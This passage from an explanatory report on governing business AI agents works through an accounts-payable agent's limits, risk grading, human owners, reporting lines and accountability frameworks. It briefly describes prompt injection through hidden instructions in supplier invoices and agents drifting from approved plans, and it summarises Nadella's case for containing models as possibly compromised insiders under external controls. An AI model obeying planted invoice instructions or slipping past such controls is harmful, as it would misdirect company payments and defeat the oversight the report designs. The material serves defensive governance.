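If an invoice for £1,840 arrives against an order for £1,825, the agent schedules the payment because the difference is £15, or about 0.8%. If a supplier sends two invoices for £1,900 against a single order for £3,800, both go to a person because the limit applies to the whole order, however it is billed. An invoice for £600 with new bank details also goes to a person, despite the small amount, because a fraudster posing as a supplier would need to change those details.

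The retailer needs the daily limit as well as the limit per order, because an agent that scheduled 500 false invoices for £1,900 each would never exceed the limit per order, and the retailer would lose £950,000. To set the daily limit, the retailer can divide the loss it could accept from a single fault by the number of working days its staff would take to notice one. If the finance director can accept losing £80,000 and the accounts staff would notice within two days, the limit is £40,000 a day, which leaves room above the usual £30,000. If the staff would take five days, the limit would have to be £16,000, which is too low for normal business. The retailer would then need faster checks or an agent with a smaller job.

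Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses a similar ceiling for an agent that runs its monthly payroll. As IMDA describes it, the human resources director issues a digital credential before each run. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims, and the maximum total transfer, which is base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. A tight ceiling works for payroll because a company knows roughly what it will owe. Invoices vary more, so the retailer has to leave a wider margin.

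The wording of the purpose also matters. "Pay suppliers promptly" would steer the agent towards paying doubtful invoices, much as a desire to satisfy customers accompanied the bad refunds in the first section. Stating what may start the agent also helps. At Bank of Singapore, agents that draft memos on the source of a client's wealth run only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and people make the decisions.

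An expiry date forces someone to decide whether the agent should continue. Without one, the agent can keep its access long after the project has ended and the people who set it up have left. IMDA advises firms to enforce limits through access controls rather than rely on prompts (see the section on tracing actions). The next section covers who signs for the role.

### Grading an agent by risk

After drafting the role, the retailer has to decide how closely people should supervise the agent's work. IMDA lists factors that affect how much harm an agent could do and how likely that harm is. Four of them account for most of the grade in this case.

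**Reversibility.** Accounts staff can cancel a scheduled payment until the bank sends it. After that, recovering the money depends on the recipient. The retailer can therefore lower the risk by holding every payment until the next working day, without changing the agent.

The agent's financial limits keep the likely loss from one fault to about £80,000, provided staff notice the fault within two days. The agent also has no access to payroll or customer records, so it cannot leak them.

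**Access to outside systems.** An agent that can send data out can leak it, and one that reads outside material is open to prompt injection, in which text in a document works as an instruction to the model. The accounts-payable agent cannot browse the web, but all its invoices come from outside, and anyone who knows the mailbox address can send one with a hidden instruction.

IMDA treats autonomy as a cause of risk because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a fixed procedure. But the firm also decides how much autonomy to give the agent, so it makes sense to grade the other three factors first and then choose the level of autonomy they justify.

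IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. These work better when assigned to each task than to the agent as a whole, since the same agent can do both harmless and risky work.

| Level | What the person does | Example in accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | All work during a trial period |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as a payment or a change to a database, and can take over at any time | Clearing a backlog of old, unmatched invoices |
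| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | Scheduling payments, with approval above £2,000 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing in advance but may audit the work later | Reading invoices and matching them to orders |

IMDA gives no formula for turning the factors into a level. Dayos, an automation company whose agent handles its internal IT requests, made a simple one. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not work on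 the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

The scheme is easy to copy, but one of its classifications looks doubtful. Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access from the wrong person, but that person keeps any files they have already copied. Firms should grade the reversibility of the consequences as well as that of the action.

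### Is the agent staff or software?

Some firms go beyond a written role and treat the agent as a member of staff. At the US bank BNY, agents have logins, email addresses, human managers and performance reviews, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (Picker and Shah, 2026) puts the number of these agents at 134. Nine of them report to the bank's head of payment operations, who also oversees thousands of people. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that other large US banks are assigning jobs to agents too.

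Lattice, which makes human resources software, tried something similar in July 2024. It announced that its product would hold employee records for AI workers, including their onboarding, goals and manager, but dropped the plan within days after an outcry. Much of the criticism was that the records treated software as equal to people, which is a separate concern from whether anyone will answer for the software's mistakes.

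The title "employee" is a poor guide to an agent's authority. Microsoft's customer case study *The making of a frontier firm* describes a digital employee at BNY that handles payment questions. It reads a client's email, judges its urgency, collects records from several systems and drafts a reply for a human manager to review. It cannot send the reply itself, so it has less authority than most junior clerks.

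Treating agents as staff brings useful controls. Personnel procedures require a firm to name a manager, list the systems a newcomer may use, review the work at fixed intervals and close the account when the job ends. Many software projects have no such routine. A performance review of an agent is a software test, and its value lies in being repeated on a regular schedule. But these procedures don't supply anything that depends on the worker being human. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, a sponsored account of a June 2026 discussion among risk and AI specialists in finance, contrasts an employee's incentives, training and judgement with an agent's instructions, permissions and logs. One participant asked whether to onboard an agent as a "digital person" with an owner. Others replied that this would not settle who answers for a process that crosses several departments.

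Trent takes the opposite side, writing that "an AI agent is not a coworker". Programmers give conventional software a goal and a method, while an agent receives a goal and works out much of the method itself. But people still choose the goal, the tools, the data and which steps need approval. When someone reports that "the bot decided", Trent wants investigators to look for a vague goal, excessive permissions or a missing test, as they would after any other software failure.

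The experiment by Wiles and colleagues partly supports this view, since the "AI employee" label led some managers to catch fewer errors and accept less accountability themselves. But Trent finds the comparison with people hard to avoid, and likens an agent to a fast, unpredictable intern with access to live systems.

Treating an agent as software brings testing, version control and formal approval of changes, but it can leave out the fact that the software is making decisions. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. The five in finance worked with automated systems that approved or refused loans, and they had to explain to customers decisions they had not made, which Lee and colleagues call accountability-authority asymmetry. The sample is small and the systems were not necessarily built on language models, but the finding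 suggests that plain language is not enough, since a bank can call its loan system software and still leave a branch employee to take the blame for it.

### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026) that companies should manage AI models the way they manage "insider risk". Security teams use this term for the harm that people with legitimate access can do, whether by mistake, out of malice or because an attacker controls their account.

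Nadella argues that engineers could trace the behaviour of older software to particular code, but nobody can trace a model's output to specific training data or settings inside the model. Companies still give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. Any capable actor with that much access can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker. He concludes that companies should assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start, without having to decide whether it is malicious.

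The controls therefore have to sit outside the model, where it cannot alter them. Nadella traces this to a 1970s principle of information security, that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanism that enforces its permissions. He wants companies to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He also recommends tamper-proof records, checks that do not rely on the model under review, and prompt disclosure of failures. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, highlights Nadella's demand that an authorized person always be able to stop a model mid-task.

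Nadella's argument is sound, though he has a commercial interest in it because Microsoft sells identity software for agents. It fits the accounts-payable agent well. If a hidden instruction in an invoice takes over the model, the agent still cannot change bank details or schedule more than £40,000 in payments a day, because the payment system enforces both rules.

Neely (2026) notes in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that a brilliant analyst does not automatically get signing rights over the treasury account, because ability and delegated authority are separate. Neely suggests putting agents on the delegations register, the list of who may commit a company to what. The retailer could record the agent's £2,000 limit there alongside its buyers' and managers' limits, where auditors already look.

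Insider controls are less effective at catching mistakes in ordinary work. If the agent pays a genuine supplier for goods of the wrong size, it has stayed within its permissions, so the controls will not flag the mistake. Nadella says that organizations should decide what a model can access, but he does not say who in the organization should decide or what the agent's job should be.

A firm can use different descriptions from this list for different purposes. It can borrow onboarding and review procedures from personnel management, and set permissions as if the agent will one day be compromised. But in reports and investigations it should call the agent software, because that is where people look for someone to blame.

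### Why listing the risks falls short

A conventional risk assessment lists what could go wrong, estimates each event's likelihood and harm, and assigns it a control. This works for software that follows a fixed method, but no committee can rate every sequence of actions an agent could take. An agent with eight tools can combine them in 8⁶, or 262,144, different six-step sequences, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool.

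Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an unexpected action in pursuit of the assigned goal can create vulnerabilities that are hard to spot at the time. Suppose an invoice arrives without an order number. The accounts-payable agent sends its standard email, and the supplier replies with the number of a different order, for a similar amount, that the retailer has already received. The agent finds a matching order and delivery record, so it schedules payment for goods that never came. Each action is on the permitted list and would pass an assessment that rated the actions separately.

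A better starting point is the worst result that the agent's permissions allow, however the agent reaches it. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, likewise tells banks to establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. IMDA adds two techniques, which are refusing by default any new action for which the firm has no approval policy, and taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through the system to see what it can influence. In this case, taint tracing would show that a supplier's email can determine which order the agent matches. The retailer could then require a person to confirm any order number that comes from a supplier's email.

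These methods limit the damage, but they don't reveal what the agent will do on a given day. To address this, two further proposals would have people approve the agent's plans and give it more authority as its record grows.

### Approving the plan

An agent can write out its intended steps before it acts, and a person can approve or edit them. IMDA suggests editing for complex cases, where a yes or no would not be enough. Suppose the retailer wants to clear 300 old invoices that match no order. If the agent's plan includes writing off every balance under £50, the accounts manager can delete that step before the agent carries it out.

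The weakness of relying on an agent's plan is that the agent plans again after every result. A plan written at nine cannot account for a supplier's reply that arrives at ten, and IMDA warns that agents can drift from an earlier plan. The explanation that comes with a plan may also be unreliable, because, as both IMDA and Nadella caution, a model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how it reached its output.

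Plan approval is much stronger if the approved plan also works as a temporary permission. The software around the model would then block any step outside the plan until a person approved a revised version. This gives the firm a finite list of actions to assess for that task. The agent loses some of its ability to adapt, and someone has to read the plan properly, so the method suits occasional large jobs better than processing 80 invoices a day. IMDA does not report how many errors plan approval catches.

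### Widening authority in stages

Firms rarely give a new employee full signing authority on the first day, and many want to treat agents the same way. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* proposes that a human trainer judge when an agent is ready to move from "intern" to "supervisor". The retailer could start its agent at the level where a person approves everything and grant the £2,000 limit only after a good trial.

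The retailer can calculate how long that trial should be. If an agent handles *n* invoices without an error, and the invoices are independent and typical of future ones, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 invoices without a mistake. At 76 small invoices a day, that is a practical trial of about 40 working days. At one error in 1,000, the agent would still make a mistake about every 13 working days, but each would cost at most £2,000.

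The calculation depends on someone having checked the invoices properly, since a reviewer who approves everything will also produce a perfect record. It also assumes that later invoices will resemble those in the trial, but a fraudster will look for the unusual case that the trial missed. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, and that succeeding reliably over repeated attempts often matters more than being able to succeed at all. When the model changes, the retailer should move the agent back to an earlier stage until it has repeated at least part of the trial. IMDA suggests that a model update or a change in autonomy may call for a full governance review.

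Some organizations base an agent's authority less on its record than on whether their own controls are ready. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced two coding agents in October 2025. At first it limited them to its own employees and low-risk systems, and did not let them connect to outside tools. It set up central logging and tested a safer way to make those connections before it began extending access to other agencies. The drug company MSD grades its agents on five levels and is building software that enforces its policies while an agent runs. It will not allow the higher levels until that software is in place. This approach is easier to reconcile with Nadella's advice, because an organization can give the agent more to do without trusting the model more.

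A good record is least useful for the decisions that matter most. The retailer receives only about four invoices a day above £2,000, so a trial of 3,000 would take roughly three years, and the supplier would almost certainly have replaced the model by then. Thousands of correct small payments are weak evidence about large ones, which involve different suppliers, more complicated contracts and more determined fraudsters. The retailer can reasonably let its agent approve invoices up to £2,000 once its record supports it, but a person should still approve larger ones, however good the record is.

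## Naming a human owner

The written role caps the accounts-payable agent at £2,000 an order and £40,000 a day, and someone has to approve those limits and answer for what the agent does within them. In its February 2026 guidance, COSO tells firms to give every generative AI tool a named owner who is responsible for its objectives, risks and controls. That person must answer for the tool's results and needs the authority to change it.

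Firms are more likely to leave out the owner's authority, because adding a name to a list is easy. If the refund company had only recorded its project manager as the agent's owner, the manager would have had to explain the refunds but couldn't have capped them, so the accountability gap would have remained.

One of COSO's examples is a tool that extracts clauses from contracts. The legal department sponsors it, decides which documents it may read, and requires users to complete a training checklist before using it. Before the tool handles a new type of clause, its owner reviews the results of a side-by-side trial. Most of the decisions therefore stay with people who can recognize a badly extracted clause.

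### Four roles that people call "owner"

The business owner is accountable for why an agent exists, what it is allowed to do and how well it performs. At the retailer, this should be the head of accounts payable, who is already accountable for payments to suppliers.

The technical owner builds and maintains the agent, manages its credentials and installs updates. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, include a business owner and a technical owner in the minimum controls for a small or medium-sized company. They also recommend a one-page charter that records the agent's purpose, its permitted and forbidden actions, its human owner and how to shut it down. They draw on other people's studies and have not tried the charter in a company, but a single page takes little effort to write and try.

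A control owner answers for one check. The retailer's financial controller, for example, could own the payment limits and have to show that the payment system enforces them. COSO describes a control owner who approves journal entries after repeating an AI system's matching on all or a sample of them. If management instead approves the entries using only the AI's output, it is relying on the AI, and the control needs stronger evidence to support it.

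The user gives the agent a task, such as clearing 300 old invoices, and is accountable for what they asked it to do. McKinsey separates this "end-user accountability" from the accountability of whoever builds and tunes the agent, and expects the two to merge as agents take over more of a process. The retailer's agent, for example, receives invoices by email, so on most days no employee gives it a task, and the head of accounts payable has to answer for work that nobody requested.

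The engineer is the person most likely to become the agent's owner by accident, because the engineer has the password. An engineer can say whether the agent applied the 1% price tolerance correctly, but is not the right person to decide whether the retailer should let suppliers overcharge by 1%.

### A responsibility matrix for one agent

COSO recommends a responsibility matrix, usually called RACI after its four labels. The responsible person (R) does the work, the accountable person (A) answers for it, a consulted person (C) gives advice beforehand, and an informed person (I) hears about it afterwards. The retailer might fill one in like this.

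| Stage | Head of accounts payable (business owner) | Automation engineer (technical owner) | Financial controller (control owner) | Accounts clerk (user) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A: approves the written role | R: builds and tests the agent | C, with a veto: agrees the payment limits | C: supplies examples of awkward invoices |
| Permission changes | A: requests the change and gives a reason | R: makes the change once both have approved it | C, with a veto: approves any change that affects payments | I |
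| Daily operation | A: reviews payments, exceptions and complaints each week | R: keeps the agent running and reports faults | R: checks that the limits still work | R: settles the invoices the agent escalates |
| Incidents | A: decides what to correct and explains it to the finance director | R: stops the agent, saves its records and finds the technical cause | C: establishes whether the limits worked | R: reports the problem |
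| Retirement | A: decides to end the agent's work and reassigns it | R: removes its credentials and scheduled jobs | C: confirms that no payments are pending | I |

The head of accounts payable is accountable in every row. If the engineer were accountable for permissions and the head of accounts payable only for daily operation, each could blame the other when an overly broad permission led to a bad payment, as happened with the refunds.

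Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* that a role matrix may record who is accountable without settling whether one person can override another's refusal. An ordinary RACI chart would not mention vetoes, and "consulted" normally means that whoever asked for the advice can ignore it, so the chart has to mark the cases where they can't.

Suppose several suppliers raise their prices and the agent starts escalating 20 invoices a day. The clerk asks for a tolerance of 5%, with no £20 cap, and the engineer could make the change in minutes. The head of accounts payable likes the idea because it would clear the queue. But the agent handles about £30,000 of small invoices a day, and the controller calculates that suppliers could overcharge by up to £1,500 a day instead of £300. Over 250 working days, the maximum loss would rise from £75,000 to £375,000. The controller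 refuses, and the head of accounts payable asks the buyers to correct the prices on the orders instead.

### Testing whether the owner can do the job

A completed matrix only records what the retailer intended. An auditor or other reviewer can test whether the owner has what they need to do the job.

| What the owner needs | Test | Result that should worry the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Ask the owner to have one limit lowered today, and time it | The owner has to persuade another department |
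| Competence | Give the owner 20 past invoices, four of them wrongly handled, and ask for the mistakes | The owner misses most of them or cannot explain them |
| Time | Compare the hours the owner's agents need each week with the hours set aside for them | The owner took on the agent and gave up no other work |
| Information | Ask what the agent paid last week, what it escalated and what has changed since the last review | The owner has to ask the engineer |
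| Personal consequences | Look for the agent in the owner's written objectives and last appraisal | Neither mentions it |

The competence test should count only the mistakes the owner finds. If it counted every correct decision, an owner who approved all 20 invoices would get a respectable-looking score of 80% without finding any of the 4 that contain mistakes. COSO warns that "assigning ownership without capability invites failure" and expects managers to be able to interpret measures of a model's performance.

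Consequences can also give an owner the wrong incentive. A head of accounts payable whose bonus depends on the share of invoices handled without a person has a reason to support the 5% tolerance. COSO wants performance objectives to cover accuracy, safety and compliance as well as how widely staff use the tool.

The consequences for an agent's owner also need limits. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes a bargain that civil servants have long accepted, in which they give up much of their discretion and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. An owner who keeps to the agreed limits and reviews should get similar protection. Without it, sensible managers will refuse to own agents or will be slow to report mistakes.

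### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that a firm can solve the problem by naming anyone. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine can meet that condition, or pass responsibility to the operator by supplying a manual. But a machine that learns can acquire rules that nobody wrote, so neither maker nor operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that in some cases nobody can justly be held responsible. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society was left with a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility could not fill.

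One reply is that a firm can assign responsibility before it switches the machine on. Schmitz and Bryson make a version of this argument about government departments. They call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears an "ethics sink", and they hold that people create ethics sinks through decisions about the technology and the institution that uses it, rather than AI creating them by its nature. They want it to count as evident negligence when an institution's design leaves room for one. They also warn that believing AI to be unaccountable can be self-fulfilling, since an organization that expects no usable records may buy a system that keeps none.

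This reply is convincing for most business uses, because an owner doesn't have to predict each action. The head of accounts payable cannot know which invoice the agent will misread tomorrow, but does know that the payment system will stop the agent at £40,000. That is enough to be answerable for the limit, the checks and the decision to use the agent. Matthias's argument is stronger against an agent with access to everything and no limits, because nobody could then say what they had agreed to answer for. Even so, his choice between giving up the machine and living with the gap omits the option of giving the machine less to do.

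### The moral crumple zone

Assigning responsibility in advance can also make matters worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described how people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders.

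One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, but a light in the control room had misled them. It showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close, not that the valve had closed. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Automation had given them little chance to practise this. People did make mistakes in both cases, but Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and paid less attention to the design that had made them likely.

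A firm can create a moral crumple zone just by filling in a form. If the retailer names a junior clerk as the agent's owner, it satisfies the rule that every agent must have a named owner, and it has someone to blame. The bank employees Lee and colleagues interviewed were in a milder version of this position, because they had to explain loan decisions they had not made.

Schmitz and Bryson offer a partial answer. They want human lines of accountability to be both clear and just, and they want people whose work an AI system supports to be able to verify that it is functioning correctly. The clerk's case meets neither requirement. Firms can therefore always assign responsibility only in the sense that they can always put someone's name on a form. Assigning it fairly requires authority, time and information, which a firm may be unwilling to provide.

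### Checking for a real anchor

Wang and Liu offer a way to tell the two situations apart. They define a responsibility anchor as a person, or a formal role in an organization, with the authority to accept or reject the risk that remains in a piece of software after all the checks. An agent can do the work, but in their model it can never be an anchor. To find out who is one, they look at three kinds of evidence:

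- the formal rules, such as job definitions, contracts and approval policies
- the technical permissions, such as who can release a change or reverse it
- actual practice, meaning who really accepts, rejects and overrides changes.

When these disagree, Wang and Liu want the firm to record the conflict and resolve it before allowing the change. Suppose the retailer's policy names the head of accounts payable as owner, the payment system accepts new limits only from the engineer, and in practice the engineer does whatever the finance director's deputy requests. The policy looks fine on its own, but the retailer has no valid way to approve a higher limit.

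Their rule for approving a change also suits the retailer. The change must first pass its engineering checks, and then every anchor whose agreement it requires must accept it:

accepted = checks passed AND accepted by anchor 1 AND accepted by anchor 2 …

If the head of accounts payable and the financial controller must both sign changes to payment limits, a change with only one signature stays pending. If the controller's post is vacant, the change fails because nobody has the authority to accept that part of the risk. Distinguishing the two cases stops a project team from treating a vacant post as consent.

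Wang and Liu wrote their framework for software teams and present it as a theory that still needs testing. They observe that a founder who goes from one coding agent to twenty remains the sole anchor, because the right to accept the risk has not moved to anyone else. This is formally correct, but it does not account for the founder having no more time to supervise twenty agents than one. The three kinds of evidence can establish an owner's authority, but the separate tests above are still needed for time and competence.

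The same problem may be common at the top of large firms. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026. According to CIO Dive, two-thirds of the chief information officers and chief technology officers said they were held accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Few executives fully control anything they answer for, and IBM sells AI governance products, so the figure probably overstates the number of true crumple zones. But 70% of the executives also said teams were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track, and executives can't control systems they don't know about.

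### How Microsoft records owners

Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's product for managing agents' identities and access, separates three roles. A sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the firm still needs it. An owner is a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials. A manager is the person the agent reports to in the organization's hierarchy. Creating an agent identity requires at least one sponsor, but owners and managers are optional.

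Microsoft's "owner" is the technical owner, while the named owner in COSO's guidance is much closer to Microsoft's "sponsor". A firm that reads COSO's guidance and then fills in Microsoft's "owner" field will probably record the engineer instead of the sponsor.

A sponsor can request access for the agent and, during an incident, judge whether its behaviour was expected, but cannot change its settings. Sponsors used to be able to switch an agent off and on again. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) recorded a change in September that lets them only switch it off, so an owner or administrator has to restore it. This is a sensible safeguard, since a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart, but it means the software alone doesn't give a sponsor the authority COSO's standard requires. The retailer would need a rule requiring the engineer to carry out the sponsor's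 decisions about limits.

The required field also does not guarantee a suitable sponsor. If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Microsoft's software makes that employee the sponsor. The field is therefore always filled, but the sponsor may be a developer who knows nothing about supplier payments. A firm can avoid this by refusing to activate an agent until the business owner has accepted the role in person.

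### When the owner leaves or changes job

An agent keeps working when its owner leaves. If the head of accounts payable resigned just after a renewal and nobody took over, the agent could keep making payments for about 125 working days before its six-month expiry date stopped it. At £30,000 a day, it would pay out £3.75 million while it had no owner.

According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, sponsorship transfers automatically to a departing sponsor's manager. However, Microsoft's instructions for administrators list the transfer as a task that a firm can add to its workflow for staff who leave or change jobs. Two other tasks email the manager and any co-sponsors. The safest course is to close a test account and see what happens to the agents it sponsors.

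Even when a transfer succeeds, the new owner may not oversee the agent. Microsoft warns that without these workflows, agents pass to the manager and nobody receives an alert. The finance director could become the sponsor of the accounts-payable agent without knowing that it exists. The register would still list a current employee for every agent, so a reviewer who only looked for blanks would miss the problem. To find it, the reviewer would have to ask the finance director about the agent's work, such as what it paid last week.

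A change of job is easier to miss than a resignation. Microsoft describes the automatic transfer only for sponsors who leave the organization. If the head of accounts payable moves to the property department, their account stays open and their name stays in the register, but they no longer have authority over supplier payments and probably no longer take an interest in them.

The human resources department already knows when an employee leaves or changes roles, so its checklist for these events should include the agents that person owns. The successor should read and sign the agent's role, as the first owner did. Until then, the retailer could return the agent to the level at which a person approves every action, and suspend it if nobody has signed within ten working days. The inconvenience is partly intentional, because a department that needs the agent will then find it an owner quickly.

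Naming a group as sponsor also ensures that an agent still has a sponsor after someone resigns. Microsoft gives every direct member of the group a sponsor's rights, so someone can always act. But Microsoft also lets a firm attach up to 100 sponsors to one agent, which brings back Bovens's problem of many hands. It is better to name one accountable individual and use the group to cover holidays and illness.

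### When one person owns too many agents

An owner with too many agents is accountable for all of them but can supervise only a few closely. The retailer can estimate a limit from the hours the owner has available. Suppose each agent needs an hour's review a week and, about once every ten weeks, causes an incident or a request for changes that takes the owner a 7.5-hour working day. That averages 1.75 hours a week per agent, so an owner with seven hours a week for this work can manage four. If the firm gives the same person 40 agents, each gets about ten minutes of review a week, with no time left for incidents or changes.

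The limit on how many agents one person owns should depend on how different the agents are as well as on their number. Fifty copies of one agent with the same instructions and permissions need roughly one owner's attention, since they share the same flaws. Four agents that handle invoices, payroll, contracts and customer complaints may be too many for one person, since few managers are competent in all four subjects. Owners also need time to approve individual actions, which the section on human approval covers.

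### How many firms have named owners

The most independent figures are also the oldest. They come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), for which the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms. Of the firms already using AI, 84% had one or more people accountable for their AI framework. But a framework covers all of a firm's AI, so this figure doesn't show whether any particular system had an owner. When asked who was accountable for individual uses of AI and their outputs, 72% of firms named executives, 64% named developers and data scientists, and 57% named the business users. Most named at least three people or bodies, which makes it hard to tell who would be held accountable first.

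Only 2% of the uses in that survey involved fully autonomous decisions. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the regulators' next survey, which was open to firms until 31 July 2026, covers agents, so its results should be more useful.

Most surveys about agents specifically come from companies that sell products to control them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports survey responses from 445 IT and security professionals, collected in September and November 2025. Only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their organization's agents had a defined owner, and 34% said that between 26% and 50% did. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

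*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on another Cloud Security Alliance survey, sponsored by the identity software company Aembit. The survey questioned 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 (Help Net Security, *Who owns AI agent access?*, 2026). Asked which team mainly decides how agents log in and what they can access, 28% named security, 21% development or engineering, and 19% IT, while 9% said that nobody clearly did. Asked who is responsible after an agent does something unintended, 28% named security or IT, 25% the developers, and only 18% business or product owners, while 15% were unsure. If those answers are typical, firms usually turn to the people who built or secured an agent before the people whose work it does. However, the respondents worked in IT and security, and may have thought first of their own departments.

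The highest figure needs the most caution. In Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026), 85% of 1,500 IT professionals say every AI agent and workflow in their IT organization has a named, accountable owner, but only 42% say accountability is clear. The respondents worked in six countries for organizations with at least 500 employees, and Ivanti sells IT management software. Its press release describes the same 85% as people whose organizations have "AI policies or oversight mechanisms in place", a much weaker claim, and Ivanti does not explain the difference. The 42% figure is the same in both documents, so it is probably the safer number to use.

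These surveys used different questions, so averaging their results would be meaningless. They also record what respondents believe about their organizations, and people cannot report the owner of an agent they have never heard of. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 82% of organizations had unknown agents running in their systems.

A firm can get a better estimate of how many of its own agents lack a working owner. It should list its agents from login records and supplier bills, because an agent without an owner may also be missing from the register. It can then pick 60 at random, telephone the recorded owners and ask what each agent did last week. If the owners can answer for all 60, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 20 of the listed agents lack a working owner.

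## Reporting lines, escalation and the authority to stop an agent

The head of accounts payable may know exactly what the agent paid last week, but that achieves little unless someone more senior asks about it and can act on the answer. Bovens calls that person a forum. A reporting line gives the agent's owner a forum and continues up to the board.

### From the agent to the board

At the retailer, the agent's records go to the head of accounts payable, who reports to the finance director. The finance director oversees the whole process of paying suppliers and reports to the risk committee, which reports to the board. COSO suggests a committee drawn from legal, compliance, IT and risk staff. It would receive regular reports on the use of generative AI, risk indicators, incidents and material changes to high-impact uses, and pass relevant information to the board. COSO sets no timetable, but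 the following one would suit an agent that pays out about £30,000 a day.

| Level | What it receives | How often | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of accounts payable (owner) | Payments, escalated invoices, complaints and changes to the agent | Escalated invoices daily, the rest weekly | Lower a limit, pause the agent, or request a new permission |
| Finance director (process head) | One page on errors, losses, late responses to escalations, and staff time spent on the agent | Monthly, and at once after a serious incident | Provide more staff, replace the owner, or end the agent's work |
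| Risk committee | Agents that exceeded their error or loss limits, incidents, agents without a working owner, and changes to high-impact uses | Quarterly | Order an independent test or a correction, or forbid a use |
| Board | The largest loss the agents could cause, serious incidents, and overdue corrections | Twice a year, and within a day of a serious incident | How much risk to accept, which work agents may never do, and whether executives are managing the risk properly |

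COSO wants oversight bodies to be able to challenge assumptions, request independent validation and direct corrective action. A committee whose minutes show that it has only "noted" reports probably isn't using those powers.

A company-wide error rate can hide a failing agent from the committee. Suppose the retailer's agents take 100,000 actions a month and make 100 errors. If the accounts-payable agent's monthly errors rise from two to six, the company-wide rate goes from 0.100% to 0.104%, and the committee is unlikely to notice. The report should therefore name each agent that exceeded its own limit.

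The reporting line also has to handle disagreements. The financial controller can veto changes to the payment limits, but in most companies the controller reports to the finance director. If the finance director could overrule the veto, it would not protect the retailer from a change the finance director supported. Appeals against a veto should go to the risk committee.

Another weakness is that everyone in this line reports on work they are responsible for. The finance director has some reason to describe a bad month as a temporary problem, and the committee may have no other source of information.

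### The Three Lines Model

Many companies deal with this by following the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. The institute published it in 2020 as a revision of the older "three lines of defence". The model divides risk work below the board among three groups:

- People who run a process, and their managers, are responsible for managing its risks.
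- Specialists in areas such as risk, compliance and security advise those people, monitor what they do and challenge it.
- Internal auditors examine the work of both groups. They answer primarily to the board and stay independent of management.

The groups are often called the first, second and third lines, but they work at the same time.

The agent's owner, the engineer, the clerk and the finance director all belong with the people who run the process. The retailer's risk manager is one of the specialists and should be able to report to the risk committee without the finance director's permission. Internal audit might test the agent's payments once a year, but should not help design the agent's limits, because it would later have to audit its own advice.

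The financial controller is harder to place because challenging the head of accounts payable over a 5% price tolerance is specialist work, but owning the payment limits is part of running the process. The institute allows one person to do both. The retailer should then have the risk manager test the limits, since the controller cannot independently challenge a control they own.

The best-known criticism of the older version came from the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up after the Libor rate-rigging scandal. In 2013 it concluded that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. The same could easily happen with agents if an owner approves a loose limit because the risk team will review it, and the risk team passes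 it because the owner knows the business.

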